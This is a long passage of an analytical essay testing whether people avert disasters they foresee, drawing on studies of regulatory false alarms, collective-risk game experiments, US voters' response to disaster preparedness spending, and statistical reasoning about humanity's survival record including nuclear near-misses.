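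The other three did less harm. In 1977 the American authorities required a warning label on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that most scientists now think doesn't apply to people. In 1968 they withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and they approved no new uses of irradiation until the 1980s. Irradiated food turned out to be safe for consumers. The fourth case was southern corn leaf blight, which had destroyed much of the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected the blight to return in 1971, so it had farmers plant extra maize. The blight did return but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed, so this case looks more like luck than a false alarm.

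Swine flu is a doubtful example too, because people can be right to prepare for a danger that never appears. If each of ten flu scares has a 10% chance of becoming a pandemic, it may be sensible to prepare for all ten, but about nine will look like false alarms afterwards. Hansen and Tickner think Ford's decision was defensible given what scientists knew in 1976.

The total of four false positives depends heavily on the definition. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism doesn't count because no regulator acted on it, even though it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. The standard of proof is also hard to meet. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If all the undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the number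 of false positives could rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

Since 2013, new evidence has weakened some of the undecided alarms and strengthened others. A 2024 review commissioned by WHO found that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. But in 2023 WHO's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical used for decades to make Teflon, as carcinogenic to humans.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, liked the idea of the study but thought the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. He wrote that they had treated ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. For dioxin, part of their evidence was an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Rules like these could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the team found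 so few false positives.

Hansen and his co-authors replied in the same journal that year. The 2013 chapter concedes that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but maintains the main finding.

Some of the verdicts support Cox. Hansen and Tickner class monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, though food regulators consider it safe for most people. They do the same for homocysteine, a substance in the blood that doctors suspected of damaging arteries, but large trials have found that lowering it does not prevent heart attacks. They also make errors in the other direction, such as listing mad cow disease as undecided, although its human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain by 2013. The count of four is probably too low, but Cox's objection hardly applies to the critics' worst examples, such as air pollution, PCBs and second-hand smoke.

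Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, their term for ignored warnings. Their list can't support that comparison, because they didn't count false negatives in the same way. The list does show that critics of regulation often chose bad examples.

The 28 real risks also cannot show how often people avert a danger, because a list of alleged false alarms probably contains too large a share of successes. Because of the preparedness paradox, critics may mistake an averted threat for a false alarm, whereas a disaster that happened, such as Covid-19, could hardly appear on the list.

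### Twenty-six alarms likened to global warming

Forecasting researchers J. Scott Armstrong of the University of Pennsylvania and Kesten Green of the University of South Australia compiled their list to predict what would come of the alarm over global warming. They used a method called structured analogies, in which researchers collect similar past situations, code their features and outcomes, and apply a fixed rule to forecast the new case.

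*The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) used a literature search and suggestions from experts to find other cases of widespread alarm over serious harm that people could avert only at considerable cost. Of the 71 cases proposed, 26 met the criteria. The alarm had to forecast a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment. Experts, politicians and the media had to endorse it, and somebody had to call for strong action. None of these criteria depends on whether the alarm was right, so the method could in principle have produced a fairly balanced list of well-publicised warnings.

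Armstrong presented the results to a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2011. His written testimony, *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), reported that none of the 26 forecasts had been correct, and that governments had intervened in 23 cases, never effectively, and had done harm in 20. The testimony called these findings preliminary, but the journal version, *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), used them to recommend that governments stop funding climate research.

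Armstrong and Green coded the cases themselves. They scored each forecast −1 if events went in the opposite direction, 0 if there was little or no effect, and +1 if it was accurate. They also recorded how the forecasters reached their conclusion, whether governments intervened, whether the intervention did more good than harm, and whether the policies lasted.

The accuracy scale does not distinguish a danger that never existed from one that people averted, since either can lead to "little or no effect". The coding is therefore subject to the preparedness paradox.

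Even so, the scale can't explain all the scores. The list includes leaded petrol, asbestos, second-hand smoke, acid rain, CFCs, radon and mercury in fish. All seven were real dangers, and several had already done great harm. Hansen and Tickner class five of them as real risks (leaded petrol is not on their list, and asbestos appears there only in schools and hair dryers). Governments acted on leaded petrol and CFCs, so Armstrong and Green must have judged these measures ineffective. But Americans' blood lead fell with the lead in petrol, and the ozone layer has begun to recover, so the list codes these successes as failures.

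Some of the alarms on the list really were false. Vaccines do not cause autism, and the famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen. The eugenicists' fear that "unfit" people would have too many children led governments to sterilise people by force, so the harm in that case came from the response. Fair coding would have shown a mixture of true and false warnings.

The criteria also shaped the list. The harm had to come from people's effects on the environment, which ruled out pandemics, wars and the Year 2000 bug. The list includes second-hand smoke but not smoking itself, and it omits overfishing. Yet it does include salmonella in eggs and dioxin in Belgian chickens, which were food scares and hardly forecasts of catastrophe.

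In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, the statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two entries he knew something about. He had researched radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Armstrong and Green scored the radon forecast −1, which taken literally means that radon prevents cancer. Gelman understood that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They had also coded the government's radon policy as harmful. The policy mainly advised people to test houses and fix the worst ones, and Gelman guessed that most observers would say it had saved lives at a reasonable cost.

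The other entry was the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, which Armstrong and Green also scored −1. Gelman would have given it a 0, because he thought the consensus was that wiring has no effect. The forecast was wrong under either score, so this correction doesn't affect their conclusion, but the radon correction does because it turns a false alarm into a true warning. Gelman liked the general approach but thought Armstrong and Green would need to start again. He also doubted whether radon and wiring, which could harm only a limited number of people, were similar enough to global warming to be useful comparisons.

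Based on their list, Armstrong and Green expected the warming alarm to prove as false as the others, and they preferred a forecast of no change in temperature. But every year from 2015 to 2025 was hotter than any year before 2015.

So the two studies reach different conclusions mostly because the researchers judged the cases differently. In both studies, the researchers did the judging themselves and had firm views on regulation. Armstrong and his co-authors had concluded that the global warming alarm was an "anti-scientific political movement" before they turned to the analogies.

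### Warnings chosen because people ignored them

The European Environment Agency published two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. Experts wrote histories of individual hazards, such as asbestos, mad cow disease and, in the second volume, leaded petrol. For the first volume, the editors asked them when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, what costs and benefits followed, and what others could learn. That volume's closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that effective action usually came years or decades after the warning, and sometimes more than a century after.

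All the cases in the first volume were ignored warnings. The editors had invited industry to send examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary but received none they thought suitable, so the second volume has a chapter on false alarms. A collection like this can't show that people usually act too late, because the editors chose cases in which people acted too late.

It is still useful for learning how warnings fail. For example, British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986 and reassured the public that there was no evidence of certain dangers, but nobody was looking for the evidence. Researchers did not start testing whether cows pass the disease to their calves until 1989, and eventually found that they do. Experiments on whether cattle could catch it from sheep began only in 1996. In 1967 a British committee raised concerns about the routine use of antibiotics in livestock,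 but nobody followed them up properly until the 1990s.

The reasons for failure are harder to establish from failures alone. According to the European Environment Agency, short-term economic and political interests led decision-makers to ignore warnings about asbestos and PCBs. That is very plausible, but the makers of CFCs also lobbied hard, and governments still acted in time. A researcher would have to compare ignored warnings with those that governments acted on to find out how much lobbying raises the chance of failure.

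The first volume counts CFCs among its late lessons, partly because decades passed before anyone suspected they were harmful. Armstrong therefore classifies the same history as a false alarm, Hansen as a real risk and the agency as an ignored warning. It is also the best example of Adams' law.

### Samples drawn without regard to the outcome

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, came closer to a fair sample by using someone else's list. He took 31 health warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971, from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of public controversies over technology, and asked in a 2004 book which of them later research had borne out. He judged 18 valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an article about the book in the magazine Resources. That is 58% valid, compared with none of the 26 in Armstrong's study.

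Lawless could not have chosen his cases by their outcomes, because many were still in dispute in 1977. But he chose controversies, so his cases leave out warnings that nobody noticed. Mazur's verdicts are also open to argument. Hansen and Tickner cite him for some of their alleged false alarms, but they class two of these as real risks: mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate.

Mazur found that warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared when the news was already full of other health scares were less reliable. The amount of publicity made no difference. These findings could help people decide which warnings to take seriously, but Mazur studied whether the dangers were real, not whether people dealt with them in time.

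In a much larger project, Peter Turchin, Daniel Hoyer and other researchers built CrisisDB, a database of past societies under severe strain. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age. The researchers wanted to avoid relying on a few famous cases such as the fall of Rome, and they included crises that had minor consequences. About half of the crises involved civil war, while only about one in twenty ended in some form of collapse. The consequences varied so much, and were so weakly related to one another, that the researchers concluded there is no typical crisis.

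The pressures behind these crises can build for decades. In the theory that Turchin and Hoyer use, ordinary people get poorer, a growing number of ambitious people compete for the same number of powerful positions, and the state runs short of money. Such crises are slow-moving, but people at the time may not have seen them coming, because the theory is modern and historians can measure pressures that went unrecognised then. In 2010 Turchin used the theory to forecast turmoil around 2020. A test of Adams' law would need many dated warnings like this one.

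A companion study, *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), examined four societies from the database that got through a crisis with fairly mild consequences: the early Roman Republic, England in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era. In Rome, poor citizens protested for two centuries against debt and military service, beginning with a mass walkout in 494 BCE. Rome was almost constantly at war and needed them as soldiers, and the ruling families gradually gave them land, debt relief and political representation.

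*When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable*, a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, lists three things the four societies had in common. Enough of the elite accepted losses, the reforms dealt with several grievances at once, and the state was able to carry them out. All four had also gained territory in the preceding decades, which gave them land and money to share out. These are reasonable hypotheses, but Hoyer and colleagues chose the four because their outcomes were mild. A test would have to count how many of the societies that fell apart had the same advantages.

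Some of these successes did not last. In Rome, conflicts over land and debt returned and contributed to a century of political violence that began in 133 BCE. Russia freed its serfs in 1861 but had a revolution in 1917. Whether these count as averted disasters depends on how long a solution has to last, just as the answer for smoking depends on the deadline chosen.

CrisisDB probably undercounts successes. Historians write more about upheavals than about quiet decades, and Hoyer and colleagues admit that crises which never became disasters are especially hard to identify.

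### The figure that Adams' law needs

Sorting the cases by whether the danger was real and whether people acted adequately gives four groups:

| | Adequate action | No adequate action |
|---|---|---|
| Danger real | Averted threats: the four societies in Hoyer and colleagues | Ignored warnings: the first *Late Lessons* volume |
| Danger absent or minor | Needless action: the 4 false positives in Hansen and Tickner; by their own coding, 23 of the 26 alarms in Armstrong and colleagues | Alarms that led to no action: the other 3 in Armstrong and colleagues |

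The placements follow each study's own verdicts, even doubtful ones. Cases of reduced harm fall between the two cells of the top row. Mazur's 18 valid warnings and Hansen and Tickner's 28 real risks also belong in the top row, but neither study sorted them by whether people had acted adequately. Most of the crises in CrisisDB belong there too, but the database doesn't record who foresaw them.

The weaker reading of Adams' law, that people avert most of the disasters they see coming, concerns only the top row. Testing it requires dividing the number of averted threats by the total number of real dangers that people foresaw. None of these studies provides that ratio. Those that focus on a single cell lack the total, and Mazur has the total for his sample but not the number averted.

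An invented example shows how much the choice of cases matters. Suppose that people issued 200 warnings over a century and that half of the dangers were real. They averted 60 of these 100 real dangers and suffered the other 40. The true success rate is 60%, but researchers who collected their cases in other ways would get very different answers:

| Cases the researcher collects (invented numbers) | Apparent successes | Apparent success rate |
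|---|---|---|
| All 100 real dangers | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Only disasters that happened, traced back to their warnings | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| All 40 disasters and the 20 best-remembered successes | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| All 200 warnings, with every non-disaster counted as a success | 160 of 200 | 80% |

The second row resembles *Late Lessons*, and the last resembles Adams' reasoning when he counted each predicted doom that had not arrived. Armstrong and Green's method could turn the same 160 cases into evidence that forecasters are wrong 80% of the time. All of these researchers could correctly describe every case they had collected and still arrive at a figure far from 60%.

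A proper test would start from warnings and follow them forward. Researchers could take every slow danger that, say, national science academies warned about in a given decade, decide in advance what would count as averting each one and by what date, and have people with no stake in the answer judge the outcomes. They would also need to estimate what would have happened without any action, which is the hardest part. A small version could take Mazur's 18 valid warnings and count how many of those dangers people dealt with before most of the harm was done.

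## Experiments on shared risk and evidence from elections

Free riding and short-term interests appear in most of the case histories, but researchers can't rerun the cod fishery under different rules to find out how much each obstacle mattered. In experiments, they can give many groups the same danger and change one condition at a time. The players in most of these experiments know about the disaster from the start, so researchers can test whether foresight is enough to avert it. Political scientists can also compare thousands of local election results to find out whether voters reward governments that prepare for disasters.

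### Paying for a shared benefit

A collective-action problem arises when each party bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only a fraction of the benefit. The mathematician Christoph Hauert describes a standard laboratory version in *Honour, Shame and Climate Change* (2015). Four players get 20 tokens each and can put any number into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among the four, regardless of what each put in. A player who contributes one token therefore gets half a token back, while the other three gain one and a half between them.

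If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 40 tokens. If one player keeps 20 tokens while the others contribute everything, the free rider ends up with 50 and the others with 30 each. Each player does better by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but if everyone contributes nothing, they all end up with 20. In experiments, players usually contribute a lot at first and then less and less.

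A known threshold can make paying the best choice for a player as well as for the group. Suppose that the four players must pay 40 tokens in total to prevent a disaster, and that they lose everything they have kept if they fall short. If the other three have paid 10 each, the fourth can pay 10 and keep 10, or pay nothing and lose all 20. But if the other three pay nothing, the fourth can't reach 40 alone and would waste any tokens they paid.

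So there are two stable outcomes, one in which everyone pays a share and one in which nobody pays. Economists call this a coordination problem, and it is easier to solve than the original one because players who trust the others to pay have no reason to cheat. They can still disagree about the shares, since if three players pay 12 each, the fourth needs to pay only 4.

### The collective-risk game

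In a collective-risk game, a group must jointly pay enough to avoid a probable loss for every member. The German biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost it all with a probability they knew from the start.

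An equal share of the target was €20, half of each player's money. The middle columns of this table compare what a player could expect if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything:

| Chance of losing everything after failure | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

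Only the groups facing a 90% risk had a clear financial reason to prevent the loss. Half of them did, and the rest narrowly missed the target. At a 10% risk, players who paid nothing were better off on average than players who paid to prevent the loss, so their failure to reach the target was not a mistake. People may likewise let a real disaster happen because preventing it costs more than the risk seems to justify. Adams' law, read literally, does not account for this possibility.

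In later runs of the 90% game, more than half of the groups have often reached the target. In the experiment reported in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, some players' money was also at risk for unrelated reasons, and average payments slightly exceeded the target in every condition.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures. Committed free riders did not change their behaviour, but the other players became more willing to make up the shortfall.

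Non-binding promises can also help when the players are unequal. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues. For the first three rounds, the software made three of the six players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing, which left the second group richer. When the players could choose how much to pay, the richer three still paid much less. Groups that could announce pledges were far more likely to succeed, because the richer players promised to compensate and the poorer ones believed them.

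### Early losses and free riders

People sometimes hope that a small disaster will persuade everyone to prevent a larger one. Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, tested a version of this idea by running the 90% game with 540 students in Nottingham, with 30 groups in each of three conditions. In two of the conditions, a group that was behind schedule after rounds 2, 4, 6 or 8 also lost money immediately. The loss was £1 per player each time in one condition, and rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16 in the other.

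A group could avoid these losses at no extra cost, since money paid early also counted towards the final target. Yet only 9 of the 30 groups facing constant losses and 12 of the 30 facing rising losses avoided all of them. Most groups reached the final target, but the early losses did not make them more likely to do so.

This is only a partial test of whether small disasters help to prevent big ones. The players already knew the rules and the odds, so they learned nothing about the danger from losing £1. In real life, early damage can convince people who doubted the warning or thought it applied only to others, as the reports of dying forests did in West Germany.

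Milinski and Innocenti blame the failures on free riders, whom they call "extortioners" because the other players must either cover for them or lose everything. About a third of the players paid less than their £20 share. They tended to be stingy from the first round and did not pay more when the group was in trouble. The others often covered for them. In one group with four free riders, the other two players paid £40 and £28, which saved everyone's remaining money, though the player who paid £40 had none left.

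The link between free riders and failure is partly arithmetic, however. Six players who each pay £20 reach £120, so every group that failed must have included someone who paid less than £20, and even a player who paid £18 counted as an "extortioner". The stronger finding is that free riders paid about the same amount in all three conditions, which suggests that a threat shared equally does little to change the behaviour of people who expect somebody else to deal with it.

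### When nobody knows where the threshold is

A known threshold helps because all the players can see that the group will fail without their share. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups could still cooperate without knowing how large the loss would be. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain and players did not know how much the group had to pay to prevent the loss.

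Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to stop groups from cooperating. They put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. In one condition the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computer picked it at random after the game from a range centred on 150.

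Suppose that the group has already bought enough chips to reach the bottom of this range, and that a player is considering one more expensive chip. If the range is *R* chips wide, the extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. The buyer also gets €0.05 back. Buying the chip is therefore worth its €1 price only if

0.05 + 15/*R* ≥ 1

This holds when *R* is no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was narrower than this and fail when it was wider:

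| Threshold | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Outcome in ten groups | Players who paid at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Up to €15.05 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 were completely safe; 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None avoided the loss | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None avoided the loss | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 1 lowered its risk by 7%; the rest failed | 18% |

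The results fit the prediction well. In the widest range, a €1 chip was worth only €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group, so uncertainty had turned the coordination problem back into the original collective-action problem. Almost all of the groups failed, even though they had plenty of warning, knew exactly how much they stood to lose, and had enough money to make themselves completely safe.

The players had only one round, however, so they could not respond to what the others had actually paid. Hurlstone and colleagues used a ten-round game with 240 participants at an Australian university. The participants played in groups of six. Each had $40 and stood to lose 90% of whatever they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed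 to either $84–156 or $108–132.

Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 61% for groups that got the more precise warning, 42% for groups that remained uncertain, and 38% for groups that got the vaguer warning. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 42% and 61% could be random. There is much stronger evidence that the precise warning made players pay more in the second half.

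The 42% figure reflects the expense of safety rather than a failure to cooperate. The threshold might be as high as $240, so complete safety would have cost the players everything they had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a group that cared only about its total earnings would have paid about $107 and accepted a 44% chance of success. The real groups paid $101 on average, close to that amount and about nine times the $11 that the model predicts for selfish players.

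The failure of groups that received the precise warning is harder to excuse, because they could have eliminated the risk by paying $132 in total, only $2 more per player than an equal share of the expected threshold. Only 2 of the 10 groups did so. The average group aimed for the middle of the range and left itself with a 39% risk of disaster.

These results bear on Schubert's view that people underestimate how others will respond to danger. Under wide uncertainty, people paid far more than the model of selfish behaviour predicted. But a forecaster who expected most of these groups to suffer the loss would still have been right, because most paid too little to prevent it.

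*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), a theoretical study of whether groups gain by paying for better information, identifies misinformation as a source of uncertainty about thresholds, in addition to nature. If Barrett and Dannenberg's result applies outside the laboratory, a company that profits from delay can cause it just by making people less sure how much action is needed, without convincing anyone that the danger is imaginary. ExxonMobil's public emphasis on uncertainty could have delayed action in this way even among people who accepted that the climate was warming.

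### Rewards that come decades later

Most of these games also leave out the fact that people who pay to prevent a slow-moving disaster may not live to benefit. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues tested this in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013). Groups of six players, each with €40, again had to raise €120. If they succeeded, the experimenters set aside another €45 per player. Some groups would get this money the next day and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide for decades.

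Seven of ten groups succeeded when the reward came the next day, and four of ten when it came after seven weeks, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013). None of the eleven groups offered oak trees succeeded. They raised €57 on average, compared with €108 for the groups rewarded the next day, though one oak-tree group raised €116, according to Jacquet in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

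The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of delay than its results suggest. The difference between seven groups and four is small enough to be due to chance. The oak-tree groups faced a long delay, but they also received no money, and the benefit went to strangers. A player willing to wait thirty years for €45 might still not pay €20 for a tree, so selfishness alone could explain the result.

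By contrast, people in an experiment reported in *Taking the well-being of future generations seriously* (2013) contributed more when the proceeds went to a later group than when their own group shared them. They also gave more on average if they knew beforehand what an earlier group had left them. This game had no disaster to avert, so it doesn't directly contradict Jacquet's result, but it shows that people don't always neglect those who come after them.

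Jacquet and her colleagues recommend giving people an immediate reason to cooperate, such as a reward, a punishment or a better reputation. Their game offered none of these because the players were anonymous. There were several such reasons to support the ozone treaty, since DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs within years and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

### What American voters reward

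A government that prepares for disasters spends money now and may be out of office before anyone benefits. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined whether American voters give governments credit for preparing. They combined election results, federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage for almost all of the 3,141 U.S. counties, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

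Healy and Malhotra counted money for rebuilding homes or compensating farmers as relief, and money for flood defences or emergency planning as preparedness. Rich and poor counties differ in many ways that affect how they vote, so they compared each county with itself at different elections. They also allowed for national swings and for how the president's party had previously done in the county.

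Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 in relief. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain from preparedness spending, and their estimate is precise enough that even a fifth of the reward for relief is unlikely.

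Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Since preparedness cost $670 million over two cycles and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar spent, in that cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, though they wear out. Counting later savings, with 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, Healy and Malhotra put the total value of a dollar spent on preparedness at about $15.

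Given the statistical error alone, that figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The figure is also an average over past projects. If the government had already chosen the best ones, the next dollar would save less.

The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and one cent before the 2004 election, or five cents counting grants to fire services, which mostly concerned terrorism. One would expect this shift from politicians who respond to votes, but it doesn't prove that votes were the cause. Officials whom Healy and Malhotra interviewed attributed part of the shift to criticism of how the government had treated victims of earlier disasters.

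### Why preparedness earns no votes

Despite the title of their paper, Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that short-sightedness explains the result. Voters rewarded relief spending in the three years before an election about as much as relief spending in the final year. They also gave no credit for preparedness projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term.

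The form of the spending seems to matter more. Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from collective spending, such as grants to clear debris, and found that voters rewarded only the payments. Relief for the whole community earned no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may therefore be responding to money they receive themselves rather than rejecting prevention. Almost no preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether, for example, a grant to strengthen one's own roof would win votes.

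Preparedness spending was also only $0.53 to $1.59 per person in the three years before each election, an amount few people would notice. Healy and Malhotra checked whether voters rewarded unusually large projects and found that they did not, but they could not observe how voters would respond to a large national programme.

Another explanation is the preparedness paradox. A family that receives a cheque after a flood knows the government helped it, but a family whose house stayed dry can't easily tell whether the new flood wall kept the water out. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even sensible voters may therefore withhold credit. They can't be sure whether a politician built the wall because it was needed or as a favour to somebody.

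Some evidence suggests that voters would support prevention if they knew more about it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research in which opposition to preparedness came mainly from people who didn't know about its advantages over relief or had misunderstood them. Having lived through a disaster made much less difference. If that is right, explaining the savings might win more support than another disaster would. But this research measured opinions, and a voter can approve of flood defences without choosing a president because of them.

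### From students and counties to governments

Most of the experimental evidence comes from small groups of students playing for small sums of money. *How well do economic games model collective climate action* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies of climate games and related work, 67 of which used a threshold. Students were the only participants in 92 of the 165, and only 17 allowed players to communicate. Two of the studies compared how people played with how much they gave to cut real emissions, and found that behaviour in the game may not predict real giving well.

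Martin and colleagues nevertheless think that threshold games represent treaty negotiations fairly well. In both, a few parties must decide how much each will contribute to a common target. The games are less suited to everyday choices about travel or heating, where people seldom think about a target and may not know how much harm they cause.

The success rates from these games can't be used to estimate how often governments avert disasters. Governments can inspect one another, negotiate for years and punish free riders through trade, which should make cooperation easier than it was for anonymous students. Prevention also cost each player half their money, whereas the United States expected its share of the ozone treaty to cost far less than one per cent of a single year's output. But governments may dispute the science, expect other countries to suffer most and depend on industries that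 would lose from acting, while the students all agreed that the danger was real, faced the same loss and answered to nobody.

The effects of changing the rules are more likely to carry over to real disasters than the success rates are, especially where they agree with the case histories. Wide uncertainty about the threshold made it harder for students to cooperate, and uncertain estimates of the cod stock made it easier for ministers to put off cuts. Larger stakes would not necessarily solve this problem. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, players tolerate more uncertainty when the loss is bigger and less when prevention costs more, so multiplying both by a thousand leaves the result unchanged.

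Healy and Malhotra studied real decisions with large sums at stake, but the disasters were floods, storms and other recurring hazards that usually leave most of the country unharmed, so voters could expect the rest of the country to pay for repairs. Voters might value prevention more if a catastrophe could ruin the whole country, because nobody could count on relief afterward, or less, because they would have no earlier such catastrophe to remember.

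## What survival so far can and cannot show

No disaster that people saw coming has yet destroyed humanity. Adams treated this record as a reason to expect humanity to escape the next disaster too. A run of successes is evidence, but its strength depends on how long the run is and how similar the threats were. The record also could not include a failure, because nobody would be alive to report one.

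"Failure" here means the end of humanity or something close to it. Even Covid-19 and leaded petrol count as successes by that standard, so it is much easier to meet than the one in Adams' law.

### Ten threats and no failures

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. Suppose that every threat has the same unknown chance *p* of destroying humanity, and that all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally plausible at the start. The chance of surviving *n* threats in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each escape makes the low values of *p* more plausible. Averaged over all of them, the chance that the next threat is fatal is

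1/(*n* + 2)

After ten escapes this is 1 in 12. The formula is known as the rule of succession.

Another method does without Laplace's starting assumption. It looks for the highest risk at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The answer is the 95% upper bound:

| Threats survived | Chance that the next is fatal (Laplace) | 95% upper bound |
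|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 78% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

Ten or twenty escapes are therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would accept. Laplace's 8% covers only the next threat, and the total risk grows with each threat after that. By the same reasoning, someone who has seen ten escapes should expect a 48% chance that at least one of the next ten threats is fatal.

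Laplace's starting point is too pessimistic for most threats, since it implies a 50% chance that the first one kills everybody. With a milder starting point that averages 10%, ten escapes could bring the estimate down to 5%. With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting point.

Both methods also assume that the threats are alike, but they aren't. The Year 2000 bug, acid rain and the collapse of the cod could not have destroyed humanity however badly people had handled them, so counting them as escapes makes the record look better than it is. If only two of the ten threats could have been fatal, the first row of the table applies, with an estimate of 25% and an upper bound of 78%.

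The threats must also be independent, and this condition fails too. Many of the same governments negotiated the ozone treaty and the first sulphur protocol within a few years of each other, during a long peace between the great powers. If that peace made both agreements possible, they are partly one success counted twice, and a breakdown in relations could undermine the response to several threats at once.

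### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Of Adams' four examples, nuclear war is the one that could most plausibly have ended civilisation. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk had been the same every year, the chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war would have been:

| Yearly risk | Chance of eighty quiet years | Chance of a war in the next eighty |
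|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 3% | 9% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

The years without a nuclear war all but rule out a yearly risk of 10%, and they make 3% doubtful. But they are only about twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1% as under one of 1%. Someone who initially considered those two equally likely should still think there is about a one-third chance that the risk is 1%. At that rate, a nuclear war within a lifetime is more likely than not.

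The risk has not been constant either. *How to Select Observers* (2020), a theoretical paper on selection effects, takes it as certain that the yearly chance of survival was lower in the early days of nuclear weapons. Suppose the risk was 3% a year for 25 years and 0.5% for the next 55. The chance of eighty years without a catastrophe would then be 35%, the same as under a steady risk of 1.3%. So the same history fits a present risk of 0.5% or 1.3%, or a much higher one if the risk has risen recently.

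Because the quiet years show so little, the times war nearly started deserve more attention. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, until Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, calmed him down. The physicist Max Tegmark suggests in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that Arkhipov's courage may have prevented a Soviet nuclear attack. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

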